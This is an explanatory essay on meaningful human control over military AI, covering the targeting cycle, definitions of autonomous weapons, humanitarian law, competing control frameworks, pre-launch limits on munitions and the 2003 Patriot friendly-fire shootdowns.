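# Meaningful Human Control over Military AI in Command, Trust and Deterrence

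## What military AI does and where the demand for human control came from

Military AI is software that does work that once needed a person's eyes or judgement, such as spotting a vehicle in drone video, summarising intelligence reports, ranking targets, steering a munition or planning ammunition deliveries. Much of it has little to do with weapons, and the controversy is about the part that affects the use of force. Campaigners, many governments and some soldiers want that part to stay under meaningful human control. They mean that people should have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon or military AI system to decide on its use of force and answer for it.

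### One strike, step by step

In military usage, targeting means choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each, such as a bomb, jamming or a cyber operation. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, describe a cycle that runs from ministers down to the operator at the front. Staff plan deliberate targeting days or weeks ahead, while dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations and leave a day or less to prepare. For dynamic targeting, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2013 edition, since superseded) sets out six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

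Suppose an enemy crew is driving a rocket launcher around a district and firing at an airfield. A commander has already set objectives, and staff have listed which targets take priority and which places are off limits.

To find the launcher, analysts watch the district with drones, satellites and radio receivers. Image-recognition software can search hours of video for the right shape, and other software can link the video to an intercepted signal. Fixing the target means confirming what it is and exactly where it is, and software can help by comparing the vehicle with known types. Staff also estimate how long the launcher will stay within reach, which limits the time for the remaining steps. Tracking keeps sensors on the launcher as it moves, and software can follow it from frame to frame. If the sensors lose it, fixing starts again.

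People decide whether to strike in the step called "target." Staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire) and the restricted lists. They estimate the harm to civilians and pick a weapon, and then someone with the authority approves the strike. A subordinate headquarters can approve strikes on many targets, but the most sensitive ones need approval from the president or the secretary of defense. The Joint Chiefs warned that this step can take a long time because it has so many requirements, which makes software that estimates damage and pairs weapons with targets in seconds especially attractive.

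A crew then engages the target. The crew must receive and understand the order, and keep checking the target's identity until the attack. AI can format and send the order or guide the missile. In some weapons, it can also pick out the target launcher after the weapon is fired, without anyone confirming the choice. In the final stage, assessment, analysts judge whether the strike worked and whether to repeat it, perhaps using software that compares images from before and after.

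US forces already have tools for most of these tasks. They run much of their targeting on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that brings many data sources onto one screen. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists AI-enabled tools in Maven for fusing intelligence, identifying and tracking objects, ranking courses of action, estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The comparison doesn't show whether the smaller team made more or fewer mistakes.

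Mistakes can enter a strike plan long before an officer approves it. In the 2026 war with Iran, a US strike on a school in Minab killed nearly 200 civilians. RUSI's researchers think the cause was faulty historical data that nobody had checked carefully enough. They call this a human error, but also think AI tools almost certainly played some part in preparing the strike. An approving officer who looks only at the finished target file is unlikely to catch such a fault.

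### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

Most of the tools in the launcher example are decision-support systems, which collect, rank or recommend and leave the formal decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) traces these systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which help identify people and buildings as targets, are also decision-support systems, as is Maven.

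An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area and dives on radars, is the usual example. States have not agreed on a definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes, so these debates rely heavily on the US wording.

People on all sides describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the repeated sequence of observing, deciding and acting. With a person in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected or approved. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after a person has picked the target. With a person on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets and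 nobody can watch or stop it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) popularized the three terms among campaigners.

The labels describe the operator's formal role, which may differ from what the operator can actually do. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted weapons as fully autonomous if they had a nominal supervisor but too little supervision to matter. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, raises the same problem in air defence, where operators may have a couple of seconds to authorise or veto a shot. The facts about a given weapon can also be hard to establish. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone to attack without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator performs every mission, although it had earlier advertised an autonomous mode.

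The line between the two categories is also blurring. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, proposes to treat targeting software itself as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without a further human step, whatever drone or missile it directs. That seems logically right. However, the definition would not cover a system like Maven as long as a person approves each strike, and the hard cases are those where the person approves nearly everything the system recommends. For now, large language models are in the advisory category. According to news reports, US forces used Anthropic's Claude inside Maven during the Iran war, but the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no public evidence of any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

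### Why armed forces want automation

Militaries first automated weapons to gain speed. In the 1960s navies concluded that sailors could not react quickly enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles, and by the late 1970s ships carried guns such as the American Phalanx that could track and fire automatically. Bode cites an estimate that 89 states now operate some kind of air defence system, and these weapons have attracted far less protest than newer ones. Yet the difficulty of working with a complex automated system played a part in the incidents her analysis draws on, which are the downing of three airliners and two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003.

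The volume of data is a newer motive for using military AI. Counter-terrorism campaigns might have produced one planned operation every few weeks. By some reports, the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the war with Iran. Tollast and colleagues quote a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. JAPCC, NATO's air power centre, judges in *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* that the alliance cannot strike even hundreds. Planners at NATO Allied Command Transformation want software that can narrow 10,000 potential targets to 1,000.

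Most drones depend on a radio link to an operator. Jamming, hills or distance can cut the link, and then the drone drifts off or crashes. A drone that can finish its mission without an operator does not have this weakness.

Military AI also keeps people further from danger. When US forces lost an F-15E over Iran in April 2026, the search for its two-person crew involved 155 aircraft, according to CSIS. Remote control moves the crew out of the aircraft but saves little labour, since one small attack drone in Ukraine can occupy three to six people.

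How far armed forces have got with military AI is less clear than headlines suggest. The CSIS paper states that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, but a few pages later it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Washington, at least, is clearly moving towards more autonomy. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on December 2, describes the Pentagon's next steps towards the command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

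### What the law asks of the person who decides

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whatever tools an attacker uses. Three of its rules come up constantly.

Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objectives. If the rocket launcher and a school bus are on the same road, the crew may aim only at the launcher.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A crew may strike a rocket launcher in an empty field, but probably not one that has a single rocket left and is parked against a full apartment block.

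Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. If the launcher is about to leave a village and the crew can still hit it ten minutes later on open ground, they should wait.

Proportionality is especially hard for software to apply, because no formula determines how many deaths are too many for a given military gain. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, warns that heavy reliance on computed estimates can displace the contextual judgement that the rule requires. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, raises a narrower objection in the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*. He favours AI in every phase of targeting but rejects methods whose output cannot be explained, since the commander has to justify the strike.

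The US government, by contrast, argued in a 2018 white paper that automated identification and guidance can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This may well be true of a guided missile aimed at a well-identified launcher. It is much less clear for a list of a thousand names, where accuracy depends on whether each person belongs on it. Speed also creates a legal problem. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) accepts that what is feasible depends on circumstances, but argues that a force that chooses a faster method cannot then use lack of time to excuse the checks it skipped.

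### How the phrase arose and spread

The phrase "human control" was already in use when Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, added the word "meaningful". In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and that this would be legal if the system properly assessed the legal principles. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, assured the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control.

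Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, set these two statements side by side. It observed that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, even when the weapon is fully autonomous. A promise of "human control" therefore rules out nothing until the government says how much control and over what. The paper proposed meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three minimum requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing a target, the mission and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

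The word "individual" matters as much as "meaningful". One attack might include several objects, but Article 36 holds that control stops being meaningful when a weapon conducts a series of attacks that each need fresh consideration. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control must, at a minimum, involve more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

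The idea reached the United Nations within weeks. The UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns told the Human Rights Council that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. Article 36 then wrote briefing papers for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose parties have discussed autonomous weapons ever since. At their expert meeting in May 2014, many states welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, and others wanted more work on it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credited Article 36 with the term and noted that people were already dropping "over individual attacks" from the end of it. Some meant control over the weapon system, and others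 meant control over functions such as selecting a target. The phrase spread partly because it was so loose, which is also why people who use it can disagree about almost everything else.

In those years the concern was weapons that might act alone. Decision-support software changed that, because it affects the choice of target well before any weapon is involved and leaves a person formally in charge throughout. By June 2026, when states met in Geneva for UN exchanges on military AI in general, Human Rights Watch was asking for meaningful human control over all systems used in military operations. It wanted the systems' speed and scale limited to what their users can mentally handle, and a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until such safeguards exist.

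### Command, cohesion, deterrence and three open questions

The military organisations that use weapons and software have their own ideas of control. Command is the authority to direct a force, together with responsibility for what it does. Mission command is a form of command in which the commander states the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates choose the means. It is useful in the rocket launcher case because an officer on the spot who already knows what the commander wants, and what risk to civilians the commander will accept, can act without asking first. Cohesion is the bond that makes members of a unit trust one another and act together under danger. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain.

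One question about military AI is what judgement in command requires. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) finds wide agreement that human judgement matters but considerable disagreement about what it looks like. Some would accept judgement exercised before a weapon is deployed. An officer used to mission command may find that natural, but a munition, unlike a subordinate, cannot question an order.

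Another question is what justifies trust in these systems. The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), written for a new British targeting network, tells developers to "assume automation; prove trust". Trust is hard to prove when a system is used in wartime conditions that nobody tested, and soldiers working side by side who have to rely on the system need to know when to doubt it.

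The last question is whether human control helps or harms deterrence. If needing a person's approval slows a force down, an opponent may think an attack is more likely to succeed. But a force that reacts without waiting for approval may also react to a false alarm, and an opponent who fears that has a reason to strike first.

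## What makes human control meaningful

In 2013, Article 36 listed adequate information, a positive action by a person, and accountability as minimum requirements. Since then, lawyers, philosophers and military researchers have written longer lists, which overlap but do not agree. They agree more on what fails to count as meaningful control than on what it requires. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) borrows an example of such a failure from Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, and a weapon fires at each press. That person is in the loop but has no idea what the weapon is shooting at or why.

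### Conditions drawn from existing weapons

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars critical of autonomous weapons, published the most demanding list of conditions for meaningful human control in May 2014. Under it, a commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to anything that has changed since the attack was planned. They must also take an active mental part in the attack, with time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm. There must be a quick way to suspend or abort the attack.

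Horowitz and Scharre object that hardly anyone has ever fought like this. People have attacked places they could not fully see since at least the catapult, and nobody can recall a stone from a sling. If ordinary weapons fail the test, it cannot show what is new about autonomous ones. So they started from current practice. Soldiers who storm a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. A pilot who fires beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that could shoot at incoming missiles without a button press for each one. Horowitz and Scharre considered all of this to be meaningful control of some sort, and drew three components from it:

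- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Sound design and testing, along with proper training, give them effective control over the weapon's use.

Human control can be meaningful even when a weapon cannot be recalled. A crew that understands how a fire-and-forget missile behaves controls it by choosing when and where to fire. The people involved also don't each need full information, as long as each is accountable for their own part.

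The weakness of this method is that it assumes current practice is good enough. Horowitz and Scharre cite the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 as a real case of an "accountability gap", in which a weapon hits the wrong target and nobody is responsible. Yet supervised air defence is one of the practices from which they derive their standard. Crewed aircraft may not be a safe baseline either. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons: operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), a post on the Red Cross's law blog, questions whether even an F-16 pilot sent to drop GPS-guided bombs on a military compound meets the threshold for meaningful human control.

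Other lists put more weight on preparation. Boutin and Woodcock, whose framework appears in *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), say people should be able to monitor a system's reliability and to define and validate its objectives, targets and restrictions. The 2025 paper finds that standard army command procedures already do much of this and give commanders acceptable but not absolute control.

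### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) draw on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility to explain why such conditions matter. According to this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to go out and help a stranger in the street, but the phobia stops them from acting on it. A brainwashed person responds to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as a single decision process, and turn the two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

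Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so across a range of circumstances, including ones that didn't come up in testing. One example of a system that fails this requirement is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognised enemy radars by the terrain around them would have the same fault, even if it scored well in tests.

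The reasons may belong to a designer, a commander or a legislator, and they don't have to be good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is why the commander is guilty. Control in this sense is necessary for acceptable use but doesn't guarantee it.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The standard example is a drunk driver, who may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, an officer can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can influence any longer.

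The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon, nobody meets the condition, even if everyone acted in good faith. This is probably the most practical idea in the theory, since an inspector can ask for the name of the person who meets the condition. Such a person may be hard to find. Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom they cite, lists what a general would have to weigh before using such a weapon, including its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the chance that the enemy could tamper with it, and whether staff could deactivate it at once.

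Tracking has drawn more criticism. *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood, 2026) gives the example of an office thermostat whose owner sets it to 72°F, forgetting that a visiting colleague may fall ill if the room is too cold. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, but the article holds that the owner clearly controls it and has just been careless. It adds that nothing in international law requires weapons to track reasons. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to people and machines together, and allow designers to meet it by simplifying the surroundings, for instance with separate lanes for self-driving cars. An owner who checks the diary before setting the thermostat supplies the responsiveness that the device lacks. It remains disputed whether careless use is a loss of control or a bad use of it. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022)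 also finds an ambiguity in the framework and tries to resolve it.

### The NATO dimensions

Military researchers needed a definition that engineers could build to. In a 2019 paper for NATO, Boardman and Butcher wrote that people have control if they can make "timely, informed choices" that affect what an AI system does and lead to the best operational results. Unlike the campaigners, they count military effectiveness among the purposes of control. The NATO research group HFM-330 then adapted the definition to require that people can make informed choices early enough to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, whether immediate or future. Because the definition includes future effects, a choice made well before an attack can count as control.

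Earlier NATO work also produced six dimensions of control: the person's freedom to choose among courses of action, ability to change the system's behaviour, time to do so, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe these dimensions as matters of degree.

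The group's final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (NATO Science and Technology Organization, December 2025), sorts control by when people exercise it, who exercises it and what they act on.

*When* humans exercise control distinguishes real-time control from prior control. Van Diggelen (who was a member of the group), van den Bosch and colleagues describe the trade-off in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). An operator who acts in real time can have the latest information but perhaps only seconds to think, while a planner has time to think but must guess what the situation will be. The paper recommends settling as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and using real-time control for last-minute corrections.

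*By whom* distinguishes control by one person from control spread over many. One analysis that Boardman and McNeish cite counts 24 stages between the political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack, with different people deciding at each. *What* distinguishes direct control, such as steering or stopping the machine, from indirect control through the orders, procedures and limits that surround it. Boardman and McNeish note that prior or indirect control may be the only feasible kind when an enemy jams communications, a response has to be very fast, or there are more machines than people can supervise.

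The NATO report offers 17 methods for keeping control, from design guidelines to training for organisations, but no universal solution, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*.

Van Diggelen and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, under which people make all the moral decisions and machines only carry them out. A guided torpedo meets this rule because the crew chose its target before launch. They are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound, or an unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Where the machine has some freedom to interpret its orders, they leave it to experts to judge whether the rule is met.

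### A munition that nobody can recall

Suppose an officer sends a loitering munition against air defence radars. It searches a set area for up to 30 minutes and dives on the first signal that matches its list of enemy radars. The enemy is jamming the link, so nobody can watch the munition or call it off. The officer has fresh intelligence, has trained on the weapon, and knows of no civilian radar in the area.

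| Account | Is it under meaningful control? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Doubtful | A person starts the attack and can answer for it, but nobody learns which radar the munition has selected, or why |
| ICRAC | No | Nobody can notice a change or abort |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes | The officer knows enough to judge the attack lawful, and the testing and training are sound |
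| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Depends on the place | Tracing succeeds if the officer understands the weapon; tracking fails if the area is too varied for its sensors |
| Boardman and Butcher, HFM-330 | Yes, through prior control | The officer made an informed choice in time, but has no influence after launch |
| Van Diggelen and colleagues | Unclear | The munition falls somewhere between the torpedo and the mine |
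| Wood | Yes | A competent user can foresee the likely results and has limited them |

Supporters of each account might dispute some of these applications to the case. Their disagreement would be sharper if, twenty minutes after launch, a radar crew parked beside a clinic and turned on its radar. An operator with a working link would probably call off the attack. For ICRAC, the officer's inability to do so shows that control was missing from the start. Horowitz and Scharre would reply that the officer controlled the weapon and took a risk, as anyone does who fires a missile that cannot be recalled. Wood compares this sort of risk to throwing a grenade into a building that enemy fighters are firing from, when civilians might be inside. But a grenade explodes within seconds, and much more can change in 30 minutes. Wood accepts that precautions must increase with the time between release and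 impact.

Scholars disagree about when a person must exercise control over an attack. Asaro argues that a person must decide on each individual attack close to the time it happens, while Roorda thinks commanders keep control if they follow NATO targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control earlier, but doubt that current procedures give commanders the understanding they need.

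It also matters when the officer learned about the jamming. If the officer expected it and chose an area where little was likely to change, it seems reasonable to say the munition is under control. If the officer approved the launch because an operator would be able to abort, the jamming has removed one of the reasons for approving it. The munition might fly the same path in both cases, so inspecting the hardware would not reveal the difference.

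### Could designers build control in?

The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* argues that lists like Article 36's neglect the judgement people exercise before they activate a system. It also argues that accountability does not belong on such lists, because it matters only after an attack and does not affect how the weapon behaves. Umbrello, whom Boardman and McNeish cite, goes further and considers control over design stricter than control during use, since an operator on the loop may not understand why the system acts as it does.

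This is a good argument against relying on operators alone, but a weaker one for relying on designers, who cannot know that a clinic opened last week in the search area. A commentary in Just Security describes control as distributed across design, command and operation, and gives operators the tasks that nobody else can do: guiding the system, observing it and terminating engagements. An officer who expects to answer for the result will probably check the area more carefully before launch, so accountability can improve control even though it cannot affect a munition in flight.

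Another proposal is to require "mindful" control, which would emphasize the operator's attention, much as ICRAC did when it called for the operator to take an active mental part in the attack. This would at least exclude a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. But attention doesn't help someone who has only two seconds or no information, and even an attentive operator can do nothing if the link is jammed. Mindfulness therefore works better as a standard for the officer who plans the launch than as a replacement for the other conditions.

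### Extending a person's will

Wood's main claim is that a weapon with nobody in or on the loop can still extend its user's will. For Wood, control depends on the "policy loop", Sean Welsh's term for setting the rules a weapon follows, rather than on the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. If people know a weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and restrict where, when and against what it operates, its actions count as theirs.

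Wood contrasts this with systems to which people offload their will. The main example is decision-support software. An analyst who defers to a list of recommended targets has stopped exercising judgement, even if they approve every strike. The jammed munition could thus be under better control than a strike with a person formally in the loop, which reverses the usual ranking. Wood grants that good design and training can keep people exercising judgement when they use decision support.

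Wood's argument assumes that states and soldiers act in good faith, and it excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Wood also holds that a person who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is using it criminally. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that users be able to foresee the results, and it sets a very low standard for control. If reckless shooting meets that standard, a rule requiring meaningful control adds little protection for civilians, who must rely almost entirely on the ordinary law of war. Some people accept this. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish those who see meaningful control as a way to make sure that weapons comply with existing law from those who want a further requirement, which could prohibit even a weapon that complied.

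Wood calls the demand for control over each individual attack a "ban in disguise". The demand would in effect ban weapons outside the loop, and it would also cover anti-missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. But the ban is hardly disguised, since Human Rights Watch has said that only a ban can guarantee the control it wants, and Wood acknowledges that such groups call for one.

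### Is the phrase too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a definition, "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and lead to bad policy. Boardman and McNeish report that several states share this worry. Kwik shares it too, and proposed a remedy in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022). Others have proposed different wording, including "appropriate", "sufficient" or "substantive" human "involvement", "judgment" or "supervision", and "meaningful human command", but these adjectives are no more precise than "meaningful".

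A better reply is to supply tests. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook suggests judging a weapon by time, geography and discernment. The radar munition has limits on time and place, so the argument would be about discernment, or how well it tells a military radar from anything else. HFM-330 drafted sample requirements that engineers could put into a contract. One requires a system to give a trained person sufficient time to understand the situation, predict what the system will do and act. Each project has to replace "sufficient" with something measurable and test it with users. This is sensible because a missile defence battery and a ground robot should have different figures. But it leaves the hardest decision to the project team, which may be under pressure to choose a figure its system can meet.

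The vagueness helped produce agreement. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, describe human control as a watchword that gained ground across the range of opinion. Governments could accept it without deciding whether a jammed munition meets the standard. But the same vagueness is a defect in a binding rule. A treaty that required meaningful human control without defining it would forbid the munition on ICRAC's reading and allow it on Horowitz and Scharre's, and each state would choose the reading that suited its arsenal.

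The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suggests this is probably because some states had come to see the older phrase as too political. The new wording leaves the same question open. The group's 2025 draft text more usefully adds that a weapon's effects must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it. "Adequately" is vague too, but testers can at least measure how often a weapon does what its users predicted.

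## Control through limits set before launch

An officer who launches a munition into a jammed area has only what the NATO researchers call prior control. Before launch, people decide what the munition may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and what will make it abort its attack. Testers measure how it behaves, and lawyers check whether the armed forces may use it at all.

### What people can fix in advance

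A target profile is the description that sensor readings must match before a weapon attacks. It might be the pulse pattern of a radar, the shape and heat of a tank, or a certain speed and angle of descent. The profile keeps the munition from attacking things that look nothing like its target. But it describes only appearances, and the lawfulness of an attack depends on what an object is and how people are using it. A tank looks the same to a camera when its crew is trying to surrender. A broad profile also lets in civilian or friendly objects, while a narrow one misses real targets and is easier for an enemy to evade by changing a radar's frequency or using plywood to alter a vehicle's shape.

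Limiting the area keeps the munition away from places nobody has checked and caps the number of civilian objects it can encounter. But the munition must be able to determine its position, and an enemy who jams its control link will often jam or fake satellite navigation as well. A boundary also doesn't stop people from entering the area after launch.

A time limit ensures that the attack happens while the officer's information is still recent. Anti-personnel mines have no such limit unless someone builds one in. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute IFRI, quoted in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), counts a mine as an autonomous weapon because it explodes when someone steps on it. Without a time limit, a mine may still explode under a farmer twenty years after the war. Even a short limit can be too long, since a bus can arrive, unload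 and leave within 30 minutes.

A cap on the number of engagements limits how many times a weapon can repeat a mistake. A munition with a single warhead can attack only once, but a gun turret could go on making the same error until it ran out of ammunition. Once the turret reaches its cap, a person has to look at the results before allowing more engagements. The cap offers little protection if an officer launches fifty single-shot drones with the same software, because they may all make the same mistake.

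Abort rules make the munition break off on command or under set conditions, such as losing its position fix or finding no target by a deadline. Jamming can block the command, so the automatic conditions matter more. An aborted munition still has to come down somewhere, and one that destroys itself above a street drops debris on whoever is below. The self-destruct mechanism can also fail. States have accepted some failures of this kind in the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which allows up to 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With a backup that disarms them, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

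The numbers behind all these limits come from testing. If a classifier makes no errors in 150 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 2%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without an error, in conditions like those where the weapon will be used. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, argues that brittleness (the tendency to fail in unfamiliar conditions) is a design problem that operators cannot fix once a system is in the field. ARI therefore wants certification before the government awards a contract. That would expose bad designs early, but a certificate describes the weapon as it was when tested, so a new decoy or a software update can make it out of date.

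Legal review is the last check before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. A review can stop a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, or restrict where it is used, for example to the sea. However, each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The lawyers rely on the testers' data and assess how the armed forces expect to use the weapon. They may never review the versions produced by later updates.

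### How small error rates add up

Suppose a munition passes 20 civilian objects on its way through the permitted area, and its software misclassifies each of them as a target with probability 2%. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of getting one object right is 0.98, and the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

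If the officer halves the area and the munition passes only 10 objects, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Halving the error rate to 1% over the full area would have almost the same effect. Engineers might need a year to halve the error rate, while the officer can redraw the boundary in a minute.

The formula assumes the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one car doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely. In war, errors tend to share causes. Smoke, snow or low sun affects every object in the area. Families fleeing a town may all drive the same kind of pickup that the fighters use. And an enemy who discovers what fools the software will do it again on purpose.

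Suppose instead that the error rate in the example is 1% on nine days out of ten and 11% on the tenth, when smoke covers the area. The average is still 2%. Over 20 objects, the chance of at least one error is about 18% on a clear day and 90% on a smoky one, which averages roughly 25%. The original formula therefore overstated the risk of a launch on a clear day and badly understated the risk on a smoky one. Halving the area on the smoky day still leaves a risk of 69%. An officer who can see the smoke should ignore the 2% figure, even if the testers established it carefully.

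*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applies the work of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson to an accident in Kuwait during the Iraq war. Leveson objects that standard risk calculations treat the events that start an accident as independent, although they often have common causes in an organisation that has drifted towards higher risk. She also warns against confusing reliability with safety, because an accident can happen without any component failing.

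### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The accident McCarthy studied involved Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Unlike the jammed munition, Patriot has a crew at a control station who can decide whether to fire. But the crew sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. Other people wrote the target profiles behind those icons long beforehand.

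Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry that followed. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

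The battery crew saw a symbol on their radar display for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the aircrew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had to reach its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and did not have the full picture of the airspace. The battery crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

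The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the missing IFF codes and the planning of aircraft routes. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report reported that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder, the device that answers IFF queries, and said the crew had followed procedures. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules of engagement, but it considered those rules part of the cause.

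In April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake. Having three groups check a target gives much weaker protection if they all rely on similar data.

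The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending during the 30-day campaign. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot's largely automatic operation made sense under heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

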